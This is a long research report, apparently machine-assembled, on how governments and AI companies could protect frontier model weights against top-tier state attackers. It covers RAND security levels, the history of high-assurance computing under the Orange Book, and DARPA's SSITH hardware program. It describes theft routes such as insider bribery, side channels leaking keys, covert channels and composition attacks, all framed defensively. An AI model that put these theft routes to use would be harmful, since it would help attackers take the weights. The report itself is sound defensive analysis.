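# Government research programs for protecting AI model weights against the most capable states

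## What is missing before AI model weights can be kept from the most capable states?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, and they encode almost all of its abilities. A frontier AI company, one whose models match or beat the best in existence, keeps its weights on guarded servers and sells access to the models over the internet. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company. AI companies already defend their weights against criminals and commercial spies, but none can yet keep them from one of the world's strongest intelligence services once that service has made the theft a top priority. The standard for protection against such a service is called Security Level 5 (SL5). The US government has funded research on computers that resist such attackers since the 1970s, mostly for military and intelligence users, so public programs may have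 already produced parts of what the companies lack, in finished or half-finished form.

### Why a stolen copy is enough

Training is the expensive part of building a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves avoid that cost, and they don't have to gather the data or do the research behind the model. They still need chips to run it, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). They also need the architecture, the arrangement of the model's layers, which they may be able to infer from the weights. The company's safeguards don't protect a stolen copy, because its monitoring runs on its own servers and thieves can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

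The methods researchers used to make the model are also worth stealing, and over several generations of models they may be worth more than the weights. But Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights work immediately. Methods are also much harder to guard, because some of the most important ones are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

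Model weights fill terabytes, so a defender can slow their theft by limiting the bandwidth out of the building. If the only line out carries 10 kilobytes a second, one terabyte takes 10¹² ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁸ seconds to leave, or a little over three years. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" for this reason.

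This arithmetic somewhat overstates the protection from a slow network connection. A terabyte also fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and limiting network speed does not stop a technician from carrying one out. And 10 kilobytes a second is only about 2,500 tokens of text a second, far too few for a product with millions of users. Some of the experts whom RAND consulted thought limits on output very useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and severely damaging to legitimate use.

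### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. It drew on the published record and interviews with more than 30 people from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies. The vectors include unpatched software, stolen passwords, wiretaps, tampered supplies, bribery, blackmail, armed break-in and military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them. A strong defense against one category does not protect against the others, so a company with perfect software could still lose its weights through a bribed administrator.

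The team then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Experts rated how feasible each attack vector was for each class. Eight of the 38 vectors looked infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for states. A company whose security staff have only faced criminals may never have considered them. Each security level is the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number.

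| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services, which the top states can mount more than 100 times a year | Four |
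| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Eight |

RAND defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the institutions with the strongest cyber capabilities. Its definitions of the lower levels use the stronger wording "can likely thwart." *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from an industry task force, assumes an operation on the scale of 1,000 people who are years ahead of public knowledge and work for years with up to $1 billion.

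RAND's definition comes with a list of measures for a benchmark system. When the model is not serving users, its weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Key hardware components are formally verified, meaning that there is a mathematical proof that each design meets its specification. The model takes the same time to produce every answer, so that an eavesdropper can't learn anything from the response time. Suppliers are either in-house or extremely reliable, and overall protection matches what the government requires for its most tightly held secrets.

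It is unclear how far that list can be relied on, because RAND's experts disagreed about what protection is possible. Some thought SL3 measures were already sufficient against everybody, while others believed that no system could ever be more than a minor obstacle to an OC5 operation. A research program could therefore deliver every item on the list and still leave people disagreeing about whether the defenses would work, so hostile testing is about as important as building them.

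### Where the companies stand

RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could then achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Evidence since then is consistent with this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, places frontier companies broadly at SL3, though this is an outsider's estimate for the whole industry and may be too high for some companies.

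According to a security blogger's reading of the latest risk disclosure from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate espionage. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that chain together zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer is secure against those attackers. The claim about its rivals rests only on Anthropic's word, but a company has little reason to understate its own security.

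The same disclosure lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, a requirement that two people approve access, and a ban on any program not on an approved list. These are sensible and mostly conventional, but Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders cannot tell how well they work. Anthropic also expects the weights to become harder to protect because new data centers have uneven security, attackers' tools improve faster than defenses, and each barrier against misuse through the normal product makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

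An incident in April 2026 suggests how much work remains. Contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which was then on limited release and which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it and reports that nobody accessed the weights. The incident therefore didn't test the innermost defenses, but contractors with far fewer resources than a state got through the outer ones.

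The companies' published plans do not promise SL5 either. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research. It says this security should hold even against users backed by top-tier states, although SL4 by definition covers only those states' routine operations. Anthropic does not commit itself to the recommendation unless competitors do the same. Its own plan promises to fund "moonshot R&D for security", meaning unconventional projects to protect against the best-resourced attackers.

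The caution has an economic reason. IAPS argues that firms are likely to spend too little on preventing thefts that harm national security, because they suffer only part of the harm. Strict security also slows research. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that real assurance would require SL5, but that even a safety-minded company should not adopt it alone, partly because less careful rivals would pressure it to rush. Public research cannot remove that dilemma, but it could make SL5 cheaper for all companies at once.

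### What the market does not supply

Protecting an encrypted file on a disk is routine. Weights are harder to protect while the model is running, because an ordinary chip can only calculate with decrypted numbers. The weights are then in the memory of thousands of AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models, and they travel over the cables between them.

The usual answer is confidential computing, in which the hardware seals off an area of memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it, and produces a signed statement of which code is running there. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next step for weight security, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not ready for production. Products have improved since, but Thiergart and colleagues found in March 2026 that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depend on a protected area in the host computer's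 main processor to isolate memory and check code.

Side channels, which leak information through a device's timing, power use or radio emissions, are a separate problem. The large size of the weights gives less protection here, because an attacker who measures a chip's power draw may be after the encryption key instead. The key is typically 256 bits long, short enough to leak through almost any side channel. An attacker who has it can decrypt a copy of the weights taken from a poorly guarded backup and run the model.

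The table lists six capabilities that SL5 needs and that no company can buy off the shelf at the required strength. The last column is a judgment based on the evidence in these sources.

| Capability | What is missing | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened accelerators | AI chips that keep their secrets when an attacker opens them or measures their emissions. Commercial threat models exclude physical attack, and closed designs make it hard for outsiders to study leakage. | Research and engineering |
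| Confidential computing across a cluster | Protection for every accelerator, its memory and every link between chips, even if an attacker controls the host computers. Current products cover part of this. | Mostly engineering, some research |
| Verified software | Proof that the few programs with access to the weights cannot leak them, and a sealed device through which all use of the weights must pass. | Research to reach the necessary scale, then engineering |
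| Trusted supply chain | Chips, cables, power and cooling equipment that nobody has tampered with on the way. AI data centers still depend on some parts from China. | Engineering and a great deal of money |
| Secure facilities | Data centers built like the rooms where governments handle top secret material, with shielding against emissions and strict control of entry. | Mainly money and time |
| Screened staff | Vetting and monitoring close to a government clearance. Companies can interview and watch employees, but they lack the state's information and powers. | Money and legal authority |

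The sealed device in the third row is RAND's own proposal. Banks and cloud companies already keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which use a key on request but never release it. RAND wants a similar device for machine learning that would take in questions and return answers while keeping the weights inside. It can't be built by enlarging an existing module, because a key is tiny and a frontier model needs racks of accelerators.

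Thiergart and colleagues give reasons to doubt that engineering and money alone would be enough to meet RAND's SL5 benchmark, although RAND says it left out any measure that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. One reason is the composition attack, in which an intruder combines operations that are each permitted. For example, one approved routine might copy a block of memory into a results file, and another might send results files to a colleague. Checking each program separately would not catch this. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC partly addresses the problem, since its firmware verifies the sequence of tasks as well as each task, and its security does not depend on the host processor. A company could also merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify those, which needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write.

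Time is also short for the measures that need no research. Chip makers decide on security features years before a product ships, so a customer who asks for one later has to wait for the next design. Shielded buildings are slow to build, and shielding is hard to add to existing ones.

### The agencies and how their research works

Five American public bodies matter most here.

- DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds high-risk technology research for the Department of Defense and has no laboratories of its own.
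- IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, does similar work for the intelligence agencies, on a model it took from DARPA.
- The NSA, or National Security Agency, intercepts foreign communications and also protects the government's classified and military systems, so it knows the attacker's trade from practice.
- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a civilian agency in the Department of Commerce whose security standards federal agencies and many companies follow.
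- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is NIST's center for testing AI systems and developing standards for them with industry.

A DARPA program has a set end date, usually three to five years after it starts. A program manager, typically a scientist or engineer on a temporary appointment, defines the goal, wins the agency's approval and publishes a call for proposals. Several teams from universities, defense contractors and technology companies then receive contracts to work on the same problem in different ways. Each phase lasts a year or two and has measurable targets, and the manager can drop a team that misses them. A separate group often does the testing. So much depends on the manager that IAPS, in calling for more research on AI data centers, recommends two new manager posts at DARPA, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain.

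Funding ends when a research program's term is up. Technology transition, which means turning a result into something people use, then depends on a military service, an agency or a company that is willing to pay for the remaining work.

Officials describe how much work remains using technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-step scale that NASA devised and the Department of Defense adopted. At TRL 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. By TRL 4, the components work together on a laboratory bench, and by TRL 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions. TRL 7 requires a demonstration in the setting where people will use the system, and TRL 9 requires success in actual operation. Research programs like DARPA's tend to end near the middle of the scale, and the remaining steps usually cost more than the research did.

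A technology readiness level (TRL) is only meaningful for a stated use. Confidential computing on accelerators is a commercial product for protection against a prying cloud operator, but it is much closer to a laboratory experiment for protection against a state that can open the chip. The scale also doesn't measure demand, so a secure computer can reach TRL 9 in a few military installations and never find another buyer.

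## Why did the high-assurance computers of the 1970s to 1990s fail to sell?

From the early 1970s the US military paid for research on computers that a skilled enemy could not break into, and in the 1980s it asked the computer industry to build and sell them. They were called high-assurance systems because they came with strong evidence, often including mathematical proof, that they enforced their security rules. A few passed the strictest government inspection of the day, but very few customers bought them. A program to protect model weights could also produce working technology that hardly anyone uses.

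### The Anderson report and the security kernel

The research began because people had started to share computers. Older machines ran one job after another, and the military could keep them in locked vaults. The time-sharing systems of the 1960s served many people at once from separate terminals and kept everyone's data in the same memory. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted staff without security clearances to use a mainframe that occasionally held data on classified missions. A Pentagon task force under Willis Ware of RAND advised in 1970 that existing technology could not make such sharing safe.

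Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a doctorate in computer science, thought the Ware study described the problems well but offered almost no solutions. He commissioned a second panel under the consultant James Anderson, which finished its report in October 1972. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts that the panel estimated the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it couldn't share machines safely, and proposed an $8 million research program. The panel also reported that experts hired to break into existing systems had always succeeded. Patching the holes they found was expensive and probably futile, since the next team found others.

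The panel proposed starting over with a component called the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. No program may bypass or tamper with the monitor, and the monitor must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. The software that does this job, called the security kernel, runs directly on the hardware, underneath the rest of the operating system, so that a mistake in the software above it cannot break the security rules. A demonstration kernel from MITRE, a nonprofit that advised the Air Force, had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions.

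David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, also at MITRE, worked out the rules that such a kernel should enforce. The first is that a program may not read data above its clearance. A Trojan horse, a useful program with a hidden purpose, could still read a top secret file on behalf of a cleared user and copy it into an unclassified one, so Bell and LaPadula added a second rule that a program with access to secret data may not write to anything with a lower classification. With both rules in force, nobody has to inspect every program for hidden code.

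On real machines, some programs had to break the rule against writing down. A program that manages a printer, for example, has to handle documents of every classification, so the designers had to show that this program was trustworthy too. Information could also leak through covert channels, which are mechanisms that can carry information but were not meant for communication. Suppose a Trojan horse with top secret access and an accomplice program with no clearance can both open the same unclassified file, and the system refuses changes to a file while another program is reading it. The Trojan horse reads the file to signal a one and leaves it alone to signal a zero. The accomplice keeps trying to write to the file and records whether each attempt is refused. Designers could slow such channels down but could not remove them all from a shared machine.

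The Anderson panel also assumed that once the research was complete, the government would publish its requirements and capable suppliers would meet them. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, finds the panel's report "surprisingly silent" about an industry that designs products for a broad market and treats the government as one customer among many.

### The Orange Book as a market policy

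Schell's largest project was to rebuild Multics, a time-sharing system that already emphasized security, around a kernel. Some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and by 1976 the funding had collapsed. Steve Walker, a program manager at ARPA (now DARPA), kept the research going, and by the late 1970s his agency was supporting at least four secure operating systems. Government contractors were building all of them, and nobody had worked out how the results would get into commercial products.

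Walker then moved to the office of the Secretary of Defense and changed the strategy. Computer makers would build security into their ordinary products, and a government center would publish criteria and grade the products against them. Vendors objected to this less than to building to a government specification. Walker wanted to put the center in the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, because the NSA was used to telling contractors exactly what to build. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and said he would go to the President to prevent it. The center opened inside the NSA in 1981, with Schell as deputy director.

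Its criteria were published in August 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly known as the Orange Book. They graded systems from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. The counts below sum the yearly figures that Lipner gives for 1984 to 1998 and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users decide who may see their files | 1 |
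| C2 | Finer control of access, and a record of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels on data, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal statement of the security policy, and a more structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the policy | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification of the design | 4 |

The center expected vendors to pass C2 quickly with what they already had and then move up. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" for the serious work at B2 and above. They assumed that military customers would demand such systems and that banks and other companies would follow. The government paid for the evaluations and much of the research, but the plan depended on sales that no customer had promised. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations reached B2 or higher.

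### What an A1 rating demanded

A vendor seeking an A1 rating began with a formal model, a mathematical statement of the security policy, usually Bell and LaPadula's rules. It then wrote a formal top-level specification, which describes mathematically what each kernel operation does. The vendor had to show that the specification obeyed the model, using a verification program from the center's approved list. It also had to search for covert channels and estimate how fast each could leak information.

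Vendors also had to control distribution, so that customers could be sure they received the system the government had evaluated and not an altered copy. NIST's catalog entry for the Orange Book (1985) lists companion guides on distribution and formal verification, dated December 1988 and April 1989, more than five years after the criteria. Companies that aimed for A1 from the beginning had to do much of the work before this guidance existed.

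A1 did not require proof that the program's code matched its specification. Early drafts included a higher class, A2, that did, but the verification technology was too slow. In one benchmark project, each specialist verified two to six lines of code per day, and fewer than 200 people in the world could do the work. At that rate, a kernel of 50,000 lines would have taken 33 to 100 person-years. In 2009, seL4 became the first general-purpose kernel with such a proof.

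Experts disagreed about whether proving only the design was worthwhile. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built one of the leading theorem provers, called it a "travesty of mathematical proof", because one team could verify a specification while another wrote a program that did something else. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that proving code is pointless if the specification is wrong, and that the main value of verification lies in finding design flaws early. The System Development Corporation, a defense contractor, encountered the problem Boyer and Moore described and reduced it by having its programmers and mathematicians work more closely. In its early projects, the programmers changed the code without updating the specification, and the mathematicians ended up deriving the specification from the code. Later, the mathematicians reviewed the designs and the code line by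 line, and caught problems early.

### Digital's VAX security kernel, 1981 to 1990

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, made the best-documented commercial attempt. Its engineers conceived a secure system for its VAX computers in 1981, a 1982 feasibility study was favorable, and they had a research prototype running by 1984. Customers began full trials in late 1989, but Digital canceled the project in 1990, before the government had finished evaluating the system.

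*Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) describes Digital's VAX/SVS as a virtual machine monitor, which is software that divides one physical computer into several simulated ones, each with its own operating system. Customers could therefore keep Digital's standard operating systems, VMS and ULTRIX, whereas many secure systems needed new applications written for them. They could also run secret and unclassified work in separate virtual machines, which the underlying kernel kept apart.

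Paul Karger, Mary Ellen Zurko and colleagues, who built the kernel, guarded against sabotage by allowing only team members into the laboratory and keeping the development machine in a locked cage there, with no connection to the company's network. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements, compared with 1,000 instructions in MITRE's demonstration. The team never finished the kernel's formal specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines, and one member conceded that the proof work and the programming were never ideally coordinated. The team was still confident that the kernel would earn an A1 rating, and the customer trials went very well.

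The kernel was fast enough for at least one demanding use, since Karger and colleagues moved their own development work onto virtual machines running on it. But by 1989 the VAX models it ran on were near the end of their commercial life, and were slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest machines. To save time, the team had also left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, and the trial customers complained.

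Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, decided to cancel Digital's secure time-sharing system. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that Digital was better off stopping than living with an unprofitable product. The company had plans to add networking and move to newer hardware, but he did not believe that sales would ever repay the cost. Export restrictions shrank the expected market further. By the time Digital was about to offer the system, most customers had moved to workstations, which put a computer on each person's desk.

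Lipner's account calls for some caution because he was explaining his own decision, and some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential buyers. The product never went on sale, so nobody can be certain who was right. Honeywell did put a comparable system on the market, and its sales support Lipner's account.

### SCOMP, GEMSOS, LOCK and BLACKER

Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure minicomputer that grew out of Schell's Multics project, received the first A1 rating in 1985. The company sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, so the company gave up further formal proofs and aimed for B3. That estimate is probably the clearest measure of what customers would pay for mathematical assurance. The line survived in a small niche,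 and BAE Systems was still selling a descendant in 2014.

GEMSOS came from Gemini Computers, a small firm where Schell worked after leaving the government. It was a kernel for other companies to build into their own equipment. It reached A1 in the mid-1990s as part of a network processor, but it too remained a specialist product. LOCK, another Honeywell project, moved the reference monitor into a separate hardware unit that could fit several kinds of host computer. Its designers used a stricter definition of security that also covered covert channels, though critics thought this worsened the conflict between security and usefulness. LOCK did not reach a mass market either, although a form of its access rules later appeared in SELinux, the NSA's security extension for Linux.

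BLACKER, a set of devices to secure the Pentagon's communications network, the Defense Data Network, had a paying customer with a defined need before development started. The System Development Corporation began building it in 1984, and the government evaluated it for five years before giving it an A1 rating in 1991. A delay of that length would probably have killed a commercial product. The proof covered only part of the system because the developers left encryption out of the formal model. They judged that verifying the encryption functions together with the computer security was beyond the state of the art.

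### Testing the explanations

Vendors complained most often about slow evaluation. A major reason for the delay was that people who had worked together for a decade wrote the Orange Book, while the newcomers who had to apply it understood its terms differently. IBM expected its RACF security software to pass at C2, since a draft of the Orange Book had used it as an example of that class, but in 1984 it received the lower C1. In a 1988 discussion, one participant defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant. Evaluators also asked for extensive design documents even at the lower classes, and vendors hired people to write documents that their own engineers never used.

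Slow evaluations contributed to the poor sales of high-assurance computers but can't be the main cause. They made the computers more expensive and out of date, because an ordinary vendor could release several versions in the time that one evaluation took. But Digital took about eight years to get from the idea to full customer trials, and spent most of that time on development. SCOMP had its rating by 1985, early enough to test the market, and still sold badly.

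Export controls were a real burden for operating systems rated B3 and A1, the top of the scale. Lipner thought they would have blocked or delayed many sales, even to close NATO allies. The government also restricted the approved verification tools, which kept researchers from improving them. Walker complained that the NSA was smothering the technologies it should have been promoting. But export controls limited foreign sales of products that had already failed in the United States, so they do not explain why so few American agencies and companies bought SCOMP.

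Missing features explain more of the failure. Digital's product had gaps, and the Orange Book did not fit the direction of the industry. Schaefer, who helped develop the criteria, notes in his retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers. By 1990 the pressing problems were in networks. The security rules were also awkward in daily use. The Naval Research Laboratory built an experimental military message system on Bell and LaPadula's rules, and it was almost unusable. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorized changes to records than about secrecy, and they had no use for a hierarchy of clearances. The product's defining feature had no value to them, so a cheaper or faster version would not have changed their minds.

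The evidence that poor performance was a separate cause is weaker. Closing covert channels could slow a machine for its legitimate users. IBM's engineers resisted one C2 requirement, which keeps a new file from containing data from a deleted one, because they thought it would slow the system too much. A competing product included that protection and passed at C2 at about the same time, which suggests that vendors sometimes overestimated the slowdown. For the VAX kernel, old hardware appears to have been a bigger problem than the security software.

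Government agencies issued requests for proposals with strong security requirements, then waived or weakened them when bids arrived. Each program office had a reason to do so, because the ordinary product was cheaper, newer and available immediately, while the harm from a future break-in was uncertain and might fall on someone else. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe the result as a vicious circle, in which weak demand raised the cost of each unit and the higher cost weakened demand further.

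In 1987 a federal committee made the lower standard official with a policy known by the slogan "C2 by '92." It required agencies handling national security information to use systems at C2, a class without labels or mandatory rules. The center hoped the policy would create demand and fill its list of approved products. Lipner judged that it worked, because vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2 and agencies could buy little else. Completed evaluations at all classes rose from four in 1990 to 17 in 1994. Meanwhile, no company started a new system at B2 or above.

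Demand was already weak before the slogan, so the slogan is a poor explanation for the collapse. The center lowered its aim partly because so few strong products existed. The episode shows that a purchasing rule can get vendors to comply when compliance costs them little. Nobody tried an equally firm rule for B3 or A1. Such a rule might have created a market, or agencies might have waived it as they had waived their own requirements.

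Lipner's broader conclusion is that the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products. This conclusion is specific to the computer market of the 1980s, when business buyers were multiplying and did not share the military's fears. The underlying cause was the lack of committed buyers, and slow evaluation, export rules and missing features shrank the market further.

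By the late 1990s, independent researchers were showing that the evaluated commercial products that did sell resisted attack no better than others. In 2014, the American successor to the Orange Book scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems did not provide enough security to justify its cost. Most of the evaluated products had low ratings, so we cannot tell from their record how well an A1 system would have resisted attack. But it does suggest that a government can certify products for decades without making them much harder to break into.

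### What would recur for AI infrastructure

Short product cycles would be an even bigger problem for secure AI systems. Chip makers replace AI accelerators every year or two, so an evaluation as long as BLACKER's would outlast several generations. AI companies also change their models and serving software constantly, and they would face the same choice Digital did, between a secure system that lacks the latest features and an insecure one that has them. Verifying a small component that stays the same across chip generations would help, provided the chip maker agrees to keep it stable.

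Waivers would probably recur as well. An AI company that requires strong security in principle will be tempted to waive the requirement when a competitor releases a better model, just as program offices did when a cheaper computer was available. Export controls could also be a problem again if the government restricts the export of the strongest protections while companies are building data centers abroad.

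The best reason to expect a different result for a device that guards weights is its narrow workload. The kernels of the 1980s had to let people with different clearances run arbitrary programs on one machine, so they needed labels, exceptions for trusted programs and tens of thousands of lines of code. A device that guards weights has one main secret, and only a few programs need it. European critics of the Orange Book, especially in Britain, objected that its classes tied high assurance to an elaborate set of functions, which left no place for a simple device with very strong evidence of its security. RAND's proposed sealed device for weights would be the kind of product they wanted.

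Slow covert channels also matter less when the secret fills terabytes. Designers would still have to isolate the much shorter encryption keys as strictly as the Orange Book aimed to isolate everything.

Budgets are also far larger now. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of its minicomputers and could not recover the development cost, but the same cost would be a small part of the price of a frontier data center. Expense was only one drawback of high assurance in the 1980s, though, and AI companies may care more about months of delay than about money.

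Having few buyers could help, because a handful of AI companies and cloud providers could agree on one set of requirements, which thousands of government offices never managed to do. These companies also account for a much larger share of accelerator sales than the Pentagon did of computer sales. But it could also hurt, because the chip maker has many other customers who do not fear foreign intelligence services, and it may conclude, as Honeywell did, that the highest grade of assurance adds very little revenue. Research alone would not change that. The large buyers would have to commit to purchases before the chip maker finalizes its design, giving the chip maker a customer from the start, as BLACKER's developers had.

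## What did DARPA's SSITH program show about stopping software attacks in hardware?

The secure computers of the 1980s relied mostly on a security kernel to check what other programs did. In April 2017 DARPA announced a program to move more of that checking into the processor. The program was called System Security Integrated Through Hardware and Firmware, or SSITH (firmware is the low-level software built into a device). The SSITH designs did fairly well when DARPA invited hackers to attack them, but the hackers had only remote access to small emulated processors. The program excluded physical attacks from the start.

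### Seven classes of weakness

An ordinary processor carries out almost any instruction it receives. Suppose a programmer sets aside memory for 100 characters and forgets to check the length of the input. If someone sends 200, the processor writes the extra characters over the neighboring data, and an attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to take over the program. The vendor then patches that mistake, and attackers look for another. In DARPA's *Baking Hack Resistance Directly into Hardware* (2017), Linton Salmon, the first manager of SSITH, called this practice "patch and pray" and argued that it would never end while attackers could so easily exploit the hardware through software.

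DARPA wanted processors that would block a whole class of attack, however many mistakes the software contained. It chose seven classes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of security flaws.

- **Permissions and privileges:** a program gets access that it should not have.
- **Buffer errors:** a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, as in the example above.
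- **Resource management:** a program misuses memory, processor time or communications, or keeps legitimate users from them.
- **Information leakage:** private data escapes, for example through an error message or a cache, the small fast memory that programs share.
- **Numeric errors:** a wrong calculation or conversion leads to a wrong security decision.
- **Crypto errors:** a system uses flawed encryption, or uses sound encryption badly.
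- **Code injection:** an attacker's input ends up running as a program.

Calling these hardware weaknesses is not quite accurate, because most of them begin as a programmer's mistake and the hardware fails to contain the damage. The list also changed over time, and DARPA's web page for the program, *SSITH*, has errors in the chip's own implementation in place of the original cryptographic errors.

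In *System Security Integrated Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH)*, a slide presentation for prospective bidders, Salmon (2017) put about 2,800 of the 6,488 vulnerabilities that a public database recorded in 2015, or 43 percent, in the seven classes. He expected SSITH to prevent 31 percent of all the recorded vulnerabilities and to do something about another 12 percent. A further 37 percent were purely in software, where SSITH would not help. These are counts of known flaws, so they don't measure what share of successful break-ins the hardware would have stopped.

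### Schedule, budget and limits on cost

DARPA planned 39 months of work in three phases. Teams simulated their designs in the first phase, which lasted 15 months. In the two 12-month phases that followed, they built the designs on FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can reconfigure to imitate other chips. DARPA gave every team the same three processors to modify, with roughly 0.3 million, 4 million and 25 million transistors. All three used RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may build on without a license. Each team also had to produce design tools so that other engineers could add the protection to their own chips.

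Salmon set limits on how much overhead the protection could add. He presented them alongside results for an existing tagging-based design by the defense company BAE Systems. Those results came from a simulation of an unoptimized system.

| Cost to the processor | SSITH's goal | Earlier tagging design, in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of performance | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Extra power | 0% | Under 10% |
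| Extra chip area | Under 30% | About 100% |

The performance goal was therefore within reach at the start, while the extra area had to fall by more than two thirds.

Washington Technology's *DARPA calls for bids in hardware security program* (2017) valued the program at up to $50 million, but DARPA's budget documents show that it grew beyond this. DARPA listed $11 million for fiscal year 2017 and $18.5 million for 2018, and its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) added $22.8 million for 2019 and a request for $19 million for 2020. The four years total $71.3 million, slightly less than the reported cost of training GPT-4, and the last phase was still under way in 2021.

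Individual teams received fairly small sums. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Five organizations working with DARPA to develop design tools for cyber security* lists maximum awards of $11.5 million for the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, $9.8 million for the engineering laboratory Draper, $7.6 million for SRI International, $2.9 million for Cornell University and $1.1 million for the University of California, San Diego. The University of Michigan's award was $3.6 million over the three phases, according to SAM Daily's *System Security Integrated Through Hardware and firmware (SSITH)* (2017).

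### CHERI: pointers with bounds and permissions

A pointer is a number that gives an object's location in memory. In an ordinary C program, the pointer doesn't record where the object ends or whether the program may change it. A faulty program can add to the number and reach data outside the object.

SRI and the University of Cambridge replaced these pointers with capabilities in a design called CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions). A capability holds the address, its bounds (the lowest and highest addresses it may reach), and permissions such as read or write.

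1. When a program asks for a block of memory, it receives a capability that covers only that block.
2. At every read or write, the processor compares the address with the bounds and checks the permissions. If either check fails, the processor stops the operation.
3. The program can make a narrower capability from the one it has, for example to let another routine read part of the block. It cannot make a wider one.
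4. A hidden bit marks each genuine capability. If a program writes ordinary data over a capability, the processor clears the bit, and the result no longer works as a pointer. An attacker therefore can't forge one.

CHERI would stop the 200-character input at the 101st character. It also lets programmers divide a large program into compartments, each with capabilities for only the memory it needs. On a server that runs an AI model, the code that reads messages from the internet would never have a capability for the weights, so an attacker who took over that code could not read them.

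The idea dates from the 1970s, but earlier versions needed completely new software or complicated, slow processors. DARPA's *SSITH Technology* reports that CHERI runs existing C and C++ software with little or no modification. SRI and Cambridge had started work on CHERI years earlier under another DARPA program, so SSITH funded a later stage.

### Tags on data and instructions

CHERI's hidden bit is a minimal form of tagging. In a full tagging design, every piece of data and every instruction has a label of several bits. While the processor calculates a result, a second circuit looks up the combination of labels in a table of rules, and the processor keeps the result only if the rules allow it. Engineers can change the rules later, so a chip could enforce a policy devised after it was made.

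Salmon illustrated this with a storage device on which malicious firmware could set the keys that encrypted the disk. A tagging processor would put one label on the memory that holds the keys and another on the few instructions allowed to use them, and would decrypt only when both labels were present. The same rule could protect the key to an encrypted copy of a model's weights.

The drawback is that larger tags take up much more chip area. Salmon estimated that 4-bit tags would add 12 percent to a chip's area and 128-bit tags 215 percent. If the added area grows linearly between those two sizes, the program's 30 percent limit allows tags of about 15 bits, which is enough for some useful rules but far short of the 64 bits in BAE's simulation.

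### Morpheus: addresses that keep changing

Many attacks depend on knowing where in memory a certain function or piece of data is. Michigan's design, Morpheus, makes this information hard to get and soon out of date, rather than trying to find or contain every mistake in the software.

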